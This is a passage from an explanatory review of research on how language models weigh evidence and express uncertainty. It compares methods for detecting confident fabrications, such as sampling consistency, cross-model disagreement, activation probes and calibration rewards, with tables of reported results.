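Li and colleagues asked three models about the next toss and found that they weighted the earlier tosses nearly correctly when they reasoned in text before answering. Without reasoning, a record of 64 tosses was worth 17 to 30 new tosses, and a summary was worth 16 to 107. With reasoning, both were worth 58 to 67. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed the answer from the total. When they miscounted, they used the wrong count. In 179 of 183 such cases, Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched the number it had written rather than the true one. With reasoning, the median answer for a record of 64 tosses was 1,926 to 11,149 tokens long, depending on the model.

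Some recent proprietary models did well without much visible reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. So not all language models fail to weigh evidence, although outsiders can't tell whether these three do some hidden calculation before they reply.

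Models usually learn facts from statements rather than tallies, and the models tested had more trouble weighing statements. Some prompts included a source's report of the coin's chance of heads and said that 95% or 55% of the source's earlier reports had been accurate. An ideal observer would trust the unreliable source less from the start and drop its claim once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six smaller models, only Qwen3-32B did both. Reasoning did not solve this problem, because there was no count to add up. After new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B ignored the source in 54% of its answers and used various other rules in the rest.

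Li and colleagues conclude that the open models do not keep a count of their evidence and instead recover its weight each time by rereading the text. To test this, they had Llama-3.1-8B process a record of 64 tosses as usual, but blocked the later positions, where it made its prediction, from drawing on the first 48. The weight fell from 14.4 tosses to 4.2. The network had computed its internal vectors for the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48, but those vectors evidently did not carry the total.

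The researchers also looked for a direction in the model's activations that represents the weight of evidence. They took the average difference between the activations for records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to the activations for a short record. The short record was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a long one. The simplest way of finding an internal count therefore failed, though the model could still have one in some other form.

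All this evidence was in the prompt, where the model could read it again. A fact from training has no such text, so the experiments don't show how firmly a model holds it. When the researchers changed the 8-billion-parameter models' predictions by writing a vector into their activations, 16 new tosses removed most of the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. This might suggest that models would hold facts from training weakly, but a written vector is quite unlike a fact that thousands of training examples have built into the weights, and in Qwen3.8-27B the written change lasted about as well as a natural one.

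### Suggesting answers to the model

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), apply the test to facts from training. They ask a question, state in the prompt that a certain answer is one answer to it, and ask again. Repeating the suggested answer many times makes the effect clearer. They compared the model's original answer with one alternative at a time, scaling the two probabilities to add up to 1:

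| Question | Original answer | Repeated suggestion | Probability of the original answer after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of the UK? | London (almost 1) | Paris | About 0.96 after 100 repetitions |
| What is the national instrument of Ireland? | The harp (0.94) | Uilleann pipes | Near zero |
| Name a city in the UK | London (0.96) | Manchester | Still fairly high |

The model's answers to the last two questions had almost the same probabilities before the suggestion and very different ones after it. The model was uncertain which Irish instrument was right, so the suggestion changed its answer. It was not uncertain about British cities, and a suggestion that Manchester is one is little reason to stop naming London.

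To turn this into a score, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues let the model answer twice, with its first answer in the prompt for the second. If $Q(y_1, y_2)$ is the probability of that pair of answers, the score is the mutual information

$$I = \sum_{y_1, y_2} Q(y_1, y_2) \log_2 \frac{Q(y_1, y_2)}{Q_1(y_1)\,Q_2(y_2)}$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the overall distributions of the first and second answers. If a model divides its probability evenly between Sweden and Finland and then repeats whichever country is in the prompt, the score is 1 bit. If the suggestion makes no difference, as with "lakes" and "landscapes", the score is 0.

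They prove that the score is a lower bound on the KL divergence between the model's distribution over pairs of answers and the true one. The proof assumes that true answers are independent, so that hearing one doesn't change the chances of the next. The true distribution over pairs is then a product of two distributions, one for each answer. $Q_1 Q_2$ is the closest such product to the model's distribution, and the divergence between them is exactly $I$, so the divergence between the model's distribution and the true one must be at least $I$.

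A high score therefore indicates ignorance, but a model can also score low without knowing the answer, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answers. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays can score up to 8.5 bits, while one that puts 90% on a false date and 10% on another can score at most 0.47. If it gives the false date every time, the score is zero. This method is no better at detecting confident fabrications than measuring how much repeated answers vary.

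The experiments fit this. The researchers tested Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 model, on two large sets of questions, most of which had one right answer. The new score did about as well as an older method that measures how much ten repeated answers vary in meaning, and both did better than the probability of the top answer. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues then mixed in an equal number of questions of the form "Name a type of [object]", keeping only those on which the model's answers varied. On this mixture, the new score did clearly better than the older method. With the abstention threshold set for a fixed error rate, the older method withheld nearly all answers to questions with varied answers, while the new one let many through with few mistakes. But the model rarely got the added questions wrong, so the benefit came mostly from withholding fewer good answers rather than catching more false ones.

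Like other hint tests without pair training, this test relies on the model treating a suggestion as independent evidence. The model may instead treat "another answer" as a sign that the question has several answers.

A model's resistance to a suggestion might still indicate how much evidence it saw in training. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues explain this with a simplified attention head that divides its attention between the question and the suggested answers. If the question was common in training, the head can learn to give it a high score, and the output then comes from what is stored in the model's parameters. If the question was rare, the head gives more weight to the suggestion and copies it. Enough repetitions of the suggestion can outweigh even a familiar question, since a hundred copies have a hundred times the total weight of one.

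On this account, the number of repetitions needed to change an answer would work like a count of evidence. The entropy limit doesn't apply, because the tester can suggest an answer that the model would almost never give, as with Paris. Repetition is therefore a more promising test for confident fabrications than the mutual information score. So far, though, the only support is a handful of example questions and an idealised attention head, and the researchers did not measure how often any of the questions occurred in training. Zhou and colleagues' results with misleading passages also suggest that a single firm contradiction may be too strong a test.

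### Asking for a range

A simpler approach is to ask the model how sure it is of its own probability. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, have a model give two numbers for each possible answer. The lower one is the smallest probability it considers plausible, and the upper one is the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must add up to no more than 1. To summarise the ranges for a whole question, they use

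$$1 - \sum_y \underline{p}(y)$$

where $\underline{p}(y)$ is the lower probability of answer $y$. For example, if a model gives both England and Wales a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the result is 0.8. If it gives both a range of 0.45 to 0.55, the result is 0.1. A single number for each country would be 0.5 in both cases.

They tested the ranges with a puzzle that let them control the amount of evidence. GPT-5-mini was given examples of words scrambled by a hidden rule and had to apply the rule to a new word. Some letters in the examples were randomly in lower case, which made the exact output unpredictable but didn't affect the scoring. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed at a similar pace, but its uncertainty expressed as a single number stayed high. When the researchers kept 80 examples and increased the random lower-casing, the ranges hardly changed. So for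 evidence in the prompt, the width of a stated range can depend on the amount of evidence and hardly at all on random variation in the output. This is a better result than Li and colleagues found for coins, but the test is weaker, since the width only has to shrink as examples are added, not match a particular number of them.

Yang and colleagues also used the ranges to detect wrong answers to ordinary questions. The table gives AUROCs for questions with one right answer. For the middle column, the model lists its four best answers with a probability for each, and the score is the probability it gives the best one.

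| Model and questions | One probability | Four answers with probabilities | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 |

For GPT-5, the differences between ranges and a single probability are no larger than the variation between runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranges improved the AUROC by four or five points. Part of this gain may come from making the model consider several answers, which also helped in the middle column on two of Gemini's three sets. Taking the lowest and highest of five separately stated probabilities worked better for GPT-5 (0.880, 0.775 and 0.793) but scored only 0.598 for Gemini on AmbigQA, so it is not a dependable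 substitute.

A stated range is text like any other output, so the model could have learned to give wide ones for obscure questions. Yang and colleagues did compare the ranges with data similar to the training data. For each question, they estimated the right distribution of answers from how often the question and answer occurred together in a large body of text. The ranges tracked the model's distance from this distribution better than other scores did. This helps detect errors, but the distance measures how wrong a prediction is, and a model can be wrong even when it has plenty of evidence, or right when it has little. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes the model's stated uncertainty is roughly rational, which can't be fully verified.

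### Looking inside the network

Prompting can recover only information that affects the output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares four points at which uncertainty can be measured. In order, they are the updates that each attention head and other component adds to the network's internal vector (the hidden state), the vector itself, the token probabilities computed from it, and the meanings of the sampled answers.

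Each stage is computed entirely from the one before and discards some information. Adding up the updates hides which component contributed what. Normalisation then removes the vector's length, and the softmax that produces the token probabilities removes any shift common to all the logits. Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording. A method that uses only a later stage can't recover what an earlier step discarded.

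To find out how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. The probe for each stage could also use the information from all later stages, including 20 sampled answers. The table gives AUROCs for two sets of factual questions:

| Stage | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PopQA |
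|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |
| Hidden state | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Meanings of answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |

The earlier stages contain more information, as the theory predicts, but only slightly more. Adding the hidden state to the token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.036. This weakens the argument that models fabricate because the softmax discards the evidence. The softmax does discard some information, but token probabilities and repeated answers already contain most of what these probes could find.

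The researchers also trained a probe on only the parts of the hidden state that hardly affect the output. It predicted correctness well, but adding those parts to a probe on the rest barely improved its predictions, so the information in them was mostly redundant.

Two details favour the other side. The hidden state helped most when the model was confident and wrong, which is when token probabilities and repeated answers are weakest. It also helped more in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B (a gain of 0.024 on TriviaQA) than in the version with only pretraining (0.004). Further training may therefore leave a model with information that its output no longer reflects.

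Existing methods did not use all the available information. Liang and colleagues tested one established method for each stage, and none did better than the probe for the same stage. But the probes had the advantage of being trained on labels showing which answers were right. They may have learned which kinds of question these particular models tend to get wrong, and Yona and colleagues' warning that such detectors generalise poorly applies here. Because the labels only record whether an answer was correct, the training also does not reward a probe for distinguishing a lucky guess from a well-supported answer.

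### Which parts of the signal exist

Language models clearly contain information about whether their answers are right, and outside systems can read much of it without any second-order training. They can also often distinguish ignorance from a question with many good answers, provided that the model's own answers vary. The evidence that models hold a usable measure of weight is much weaker. Even when the prompt included every toss, the open models that answered directly were typically off by a factor of two, and the direction of the error depended on the wording, so a developer can't correct it with a fixed adjustment. Writing out the counts fixes the error, but nobody can do that for a fact the model learned in training.

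Training evidence may still affect how strongly a model resists contradiction. Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help test this: fine-tune one model on examples that amount to evidence and another directly on the resulting probability, then compare how quickly each changes its prediction when the prompt contradicts it. In models with public training data, researchers could also check whether facts supported by more independent statements take more contradictions to overturn. If they do, developers could measure the weight of evidence in existing models, using several extra prompts per answer. If they don't, the case for giving models an explicit evidence target in training becomes stronger.

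## Whether these signals separate true confident answers from invented ones

A model can repeat a false answer as consistently, and with as high a probability, as a true answer it has learned well. Several recent experiments test whether any signal can tell the two apart.

### Questions with one right answer and questions with several

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare two medical questions. Someone who asks which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack should get one answer, insulin. Someone who asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes could get several good answers, such as metformin or sulfonylureas. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers, grouped by meaning, and let $p^*$ be the right distribution. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between them:

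$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\,\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

If there is a single right answer $y^*$, this reduces to $-\ln p(y^*)$, the usual training penalty. Any probability the model puts on other answers then reflects ignorance. For such questions, ordinary entropy over meanings measures epistemic uncertainty, and interpreting it doesn't require a second-order output.

The first of two relevant theorems is that high entropy always means high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model's probabilities over four answers have an entropy of at least 1 bit, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above 0.81.

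The second theorem is that low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty if the model does well on average. Call an answer confident if its entropy is low enough to guarantee a top probability of at least $\gamma$. If $c$ is the share of answers that are confident and $\bar L$ is the model's average loss, then

$$\text{share of confident answers that are right} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\; c}$$

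Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. Each confident wrong answer then adds at least $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.3, to the total loss. If the average loss is 0.3, at most 13% of all answers can be both confident and wrong. If the model is confident on 60% of the questions, at least 78% of its confident answers are right. The theorem limits the number of confident errors but doesn't identify them. On obscure questions, the average loss might be 1.5, which is too high for the theorem to give a useful limit.

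With several right answers, the link between entropy and ignorance breaks. Whatever distribution a model gives, the right one could be identical to it, or it could put everything on the answer that the model considers least likely. No formula that uses only $p$ can tell which. Disagreement among models has a similar problem. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their disagreement is as large as possible, but their average is exactly right if the three answers are equally common. (The disagreement would still be a fair warning about each model on its own.)

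To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They estimated these from how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer in connection with the subject of the question. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by their epistemic uncertainty, with the range across the models. As with AUROC, guessing would score 0.5.

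| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues' suggestion test | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small neural network reading the activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All four scores got much worse, including that of the suggestion test, which was designed for questions with several answers. But high epistemic uncertainty in this sense does not always mean a high risk of fabrication. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time gives only right answers, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 0.89, above the cut-off of 0.69 that Tomov and colleagues use in one of their tests.

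*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) examined actual errors and found a milder version of the same problem. Uncertainty scores tracked errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Adding an estimate of each question's ambiguity improved error prediction, even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions turned out to be ambiguous. The entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers barely distinguished ambiguous AmbigQA questions from unambiguous ones (AUROC 0.54), but the model's activations distinguished them fairly well (0.71 to 0.73).

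When a model's answers vary, a second-order signal could therefore show whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer or the question allows more than one answer. Tomov and colleagues suggest training models to produce such a signal, either with evidential methods or on data with several answers per question, but they did not test this. Detecting a false answer that the model gives every time is a separate problem.

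### Asking the same model again

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of detection by repeated sampling. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If five of ten answers give 1961 as someone's year of birth and the other five each give a different year, the semantic entropy is 2.16 bits. If all ten give 1961, it is zero. The method is meant to detect only confabulations, the paper's term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

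*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty. Two that score the agreement between sampled answers did best overall, although the results depended on the task.

These methods miss errors that a model repeats. In a pilot test for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave ten identical answers in about 12% of its hallucinations on a set of reading questions. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when uncertain. This could expose guesses that ordinary sampling hides, but it can't help if the model has firmly learned something false. The number of missed errors also depends on the temperature. In *HACK* (2025), lowering it from 1 to 0.5 produced more hallucinations with low semantic entropy.

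Rewording the question can expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right under a different wording from those that recur under every wording. It calls the recurring ones confabulations, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the term.

On hard questions, language models can often give the same wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

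Part of this consistency came from the order of the options rather than from knowledge. When Ding shuffled the options, the largest model's preferred answer stayed the same for only 56% of the questions. A model can give the same letter fifty times because of the option's position, a cue that is absent from a free-text question about a birthday. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate for factual questions in a chat. The models are also older, and Ding considered some of the questions ambiguous or mislabelled.

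### Asking other models

If one model always gives the same false date, another model may give a different one. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. Let $s(r, r')$ be the similarity in meaning of two answers, from 0 to 1. Then

$$\text{AU} = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between the model's own answers}$$

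$$\text{TU} = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between its answers and other models' answers}$$

$$\text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

They call these aleatoric uncertainty (AU), total uncertainty (TU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU). Suppose a model always answers 1961 and other models agree with it 20% of the time. If matching answers count as 1 and all others as 0, AU is 0, while TU and EU are both 0.8. If the model and the others instead pick a random birthday every time, AU and TU are both close to 1 and EU is close to 0, although the model is completely ignorant. The names are misleading because AU includes any ignorance that makes a model's answers vary. TU is easier to interpret. Hamidieh and colleagues present it as the sum of AU and EU, but the AU terms cancel, so it measures how little a model's answers resemble those of other models.

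They tested five models from different companies, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks that included question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. To make the comparison fair, they used ten answers per question for both AU and TU. The table gives averages over the five models for four of the tasks:

| Questions | AUROC, AU | AUROC, TU | AURC, AU | AURC, TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
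| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.304 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| NQ-Open (real search queries) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.220 | 0.195 |

Across all tasks combined, the AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which is direct evidence that other models can be used to detect confident errors.

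Two of the three largest gains, on conversational questions and translation, are based on only three to nine errors per model, because each task had 100 questions and the models got over 90% right. These gains are therefore less certain than the gain on HotpotQA, where each model made 29 to 42 errors.

In *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* (MIT News, March 2026), Hamidieh says the researchers tried more complex ways of choosing the method's other models, but models from different companies worked best.

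A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), the second model reads the question and answer once, and the answer is scored by how improbable that model finds its tokens. When Llama-3-8B wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, Qwen2.5-7B assigned the date a low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. On trivia questions, the score was sometimes worse than the first model's own probabilities. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B with a supporting passage in the prompt, the score had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.885 for Llama-3-8B's own probabilities.

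### Mistakes that models share

Checking with other models works only if they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a simple formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

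If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 8.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that when two models both accepted a claim, it was false up to 37% of the time. Pairing models from different families barely reduced the errors they shared. When one type of probe was used to read the models' judgements from their activations, the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families.

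Models also make the same errors on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than they would by chance, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

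These tests probably overstate how often models share an invented detail. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they have only three wrong answers to choose from, and when both misjudge a claim they can only accept or reject, they must give the same wrong answer. If both invent a birthday, they have hundreds of dates to choose from and will usually pick different ones. Shared errors are more likely when something draws models to the same answer, such as a misconception common in their training text.

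### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Running several models takes a lot of computation, and it would be simpler if a model could recognise its own confident errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to do this. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, in five versions with either four or ten options. The models answered directly, without reasoning, and the researchers measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the right option. They added small trainable matrices to each model, along with a linear probe that read its final internal vector before it answered, and trained both to predict this accuracy. They split the questions by topic, so the test included no topics from training.

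Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of just 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.73. (Part of the difference may come from using a probe instead of a written number.)

Yax and colleagues then asked what the probes had learned. They compared each estimate with the accuracy and also with the model's output consistency, which is

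$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the $M$ options, in natural units. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88, whether the favoured option is right or wrong. Its accuracy is 0.97 in one case and 0.01 in the other. A probe that follows accuracy would catch the error, while a probe that follows consistency would miss it.

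For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

| Test questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the trained confidence was often high when accuracy was near zero, because the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the trained confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. The ten models showed the same pattern on average, with confidence's correlation with consistency 0.12 higher than its correlation with accuracy on science and medicine, and 0.27 lower on arithmetic.

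This is probably because the arithmetic test was close to the training data. The test covered easy multiplication, and training had included other easy arithmetic and harder multiplication, so a model could learn which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong. Training had included nothing as closely related to ophthalmology or philosophy. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency instead. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved further from accuracy and closer to consistency as the questions became less similar in meaning to the training questions (a correlation of 0.49). Models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects, but they learned to follow accuracy later and only on questions close to the training data.

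This is stronger evidence than an ordinary calibration failure, because the training explicitly rewarded any signal that separates confident errors from confident correct answers. If the activations contained a general signal like this, the training should have had a good chance of finding it. The result also strengthens the suspicion that Liang and colleagues' probes mainly learned which kinds of question particular models get wrong.

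Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so some errors may be undetectable from its internal state. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the models were small, the questions offered a fixed set of options, and the training target was accuracy rather than the amount of evidence. But advocates of evidence training need to explain why a model could learn to recognise thin evidence in new subjects when these models did not learn to recognise their own confident errors there.

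### Four kinds of answer

The differences between the signals are clearest in four cases: the capital of the United Kingdom, an obscure chemist's birthday that a single obituary mentioned, the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and an invented birthday for another chemist. Suppose a developer could measure each signal perfectly, and that the count covers statements linking the subject with this particular answer. A system that relied on a single signal would do the following:

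| Answer | Spread of the model's own answers | Count of supporting statements | Disagreement with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact, seen often | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| True fact, seen once | Accepts it if the model memorised it | Rejects it if the cut-off is above one | Often rejects it |
| Popular falsehood, seen often | Accepts it | Accepts it | Usually accepts it |
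| Invented detail | Rejects it only if the answers vary | Rejects it | Usually rejects it |

For the invented birthday, a count and a comparison with other models both improve on the spread of answers, because they still work when the model gives the same date every time. But they can mistake a correct birthday that the model saw only once for an invented one. If this model memorised the obituary and the others did not, their answers will differ from the right one. Hamidieh and colleagues found signs of this, as EU was worse at detecting errors on tasks where different models got different questions right (a correlation of −0.72).

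A count could avoid the problem if it distinguished one occurrence from none, but Wang's targets for those two cases differ by only 19%, much less than the trained network's typical error. The network's counts also helped little or not at all in finding mistakes. Park and colleagues copied an ensemble's disagreement more closely, but that did not help them find more mistakes either.

More precise measurement would not help with the myth, because thousands of pages repeat it. To reject it, a system needs a way to tell which sources are reliable. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) built a detector from a model's internal signals that reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers. They tested it on events after the model's training, where most wrong answers are fabrications. They point out that detectors like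 theirs, and those that use repeated sampling, by design assign low uncertainty to errors copied faithfully from the training data. Hamidieh and colleagues' results on common misconceptions fit this, since neither AU nor TU did much better than chance. They attribute those results to the variety of valid answers, but shared myths could also be a cause. The problem varies by score and model, since Ma and colleagues' logit score worked fairly well on TruthfulQA.

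## Whether better self-assessment makes models fabricate less

A model can learn to judge its own answers much better without giving fewer false ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require combining several facts, and to state the probability that each answer was right. In a model trained only to get answers right, stated confidence and accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average. The new training cut this gap to 3 points, but the model got 37.9% of the questions wrong, compared with 37.0% for the model trained only to get answers right.

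The training changed the model's stated confidence but left its answers largely unchanged. A system that withholds low-confidence answers will also withhold some correct ones, so a drop in errors means little unless we know how many correct answers were lost. For example, a system that abstained on a random half of all questions would halve both its errors and its correct answers.

### A reward for honest confidence

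In reinforcement learning, a program has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

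| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

If the model states a confidence of $q$ in an answer that has a chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q = p$. The reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules don't always favor the likeliest answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence would earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

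The Brier reward is closely related to OpenAI's proposal to tell the model a confidence target $t$. Multiplying that scheme's points by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A system that answers whenever $q$ is at least $t$ therefore scores $y - t$ at every target up to $q$, and 0 above it. Adding up the scores over all targets gives

$$\int_0^q (y - t)\,dt = qy - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{R}{2}$$

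as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows. Training on the Brier reward thus prepares a model for every confidence target at once, although the model never abstains during training.

This is first-order training because, as with the confidence target, the average score depends only on the mean of the model's beliefs about its chance of being right. The reward therefore encourages the model to represent the weight of its evidence only where doing so improves that mean. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

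The resulting confidence is moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On questions like those in training, its AUROC was 0.69, slightly lower than the 0.72 that Damani and colleagues got by averaging the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers. On six other sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the averaged probabilities, so the training helped mainly on new subjects. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on those sets was still 21 points, down from 46.

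Developers are still refining the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, keeps the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Acting on the confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried OpenAI's proposal as written. They put a random confidence target in each training prompt and penalized errors to match. This failed, because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target was. It abstained too often even at a target of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

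Wu and colleagues then used the Brier reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems. They let a program decide whether to give each answer, withholding any whose stated confidence was below the target. They tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The last column of the table counts mistakes at a target of 0.5, including both wrong answers given and right answers withheld.

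| Test and training | Right if it answers everything | AUROC | Mistakes per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 66.2 |
| BeyondAIME, reward for right answers only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 61.2 |
| BeyondAIME, Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 21.8 |
| SimpleQA, before training | 6.2% | 0.561 | 85.8 |
| SimpleQA, Brier reward | 5.8% | 0.704 | 46.0 |

In mathematics this is a large improvement. If the model with the Brier reward answered everything, it would give about 60 wrong answers and 39 or 40 right ones per 100 problems. With the target, the wrong answers that remain and the right answers it loses add up to 22, so at most 22 wrong answers remain.

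The results for facts are less encouraging. False answers fell from at least 80 per 100 questions to between 40 and 46, while the model could give no more than 6 right ones. A program that always abstained would make only 6 mistakes per 100 questions, by withholding those right answers. The ranking of answers transferred to some extent, but the model remained far too confident about facts it did not know. This only partly supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. They also took confidence from the critic, a second network that predicts the reward during training. This led to even fewer mistakes than using stated confidence on BeyondAIME (20.3) but many more on SimpleQA (76.4).

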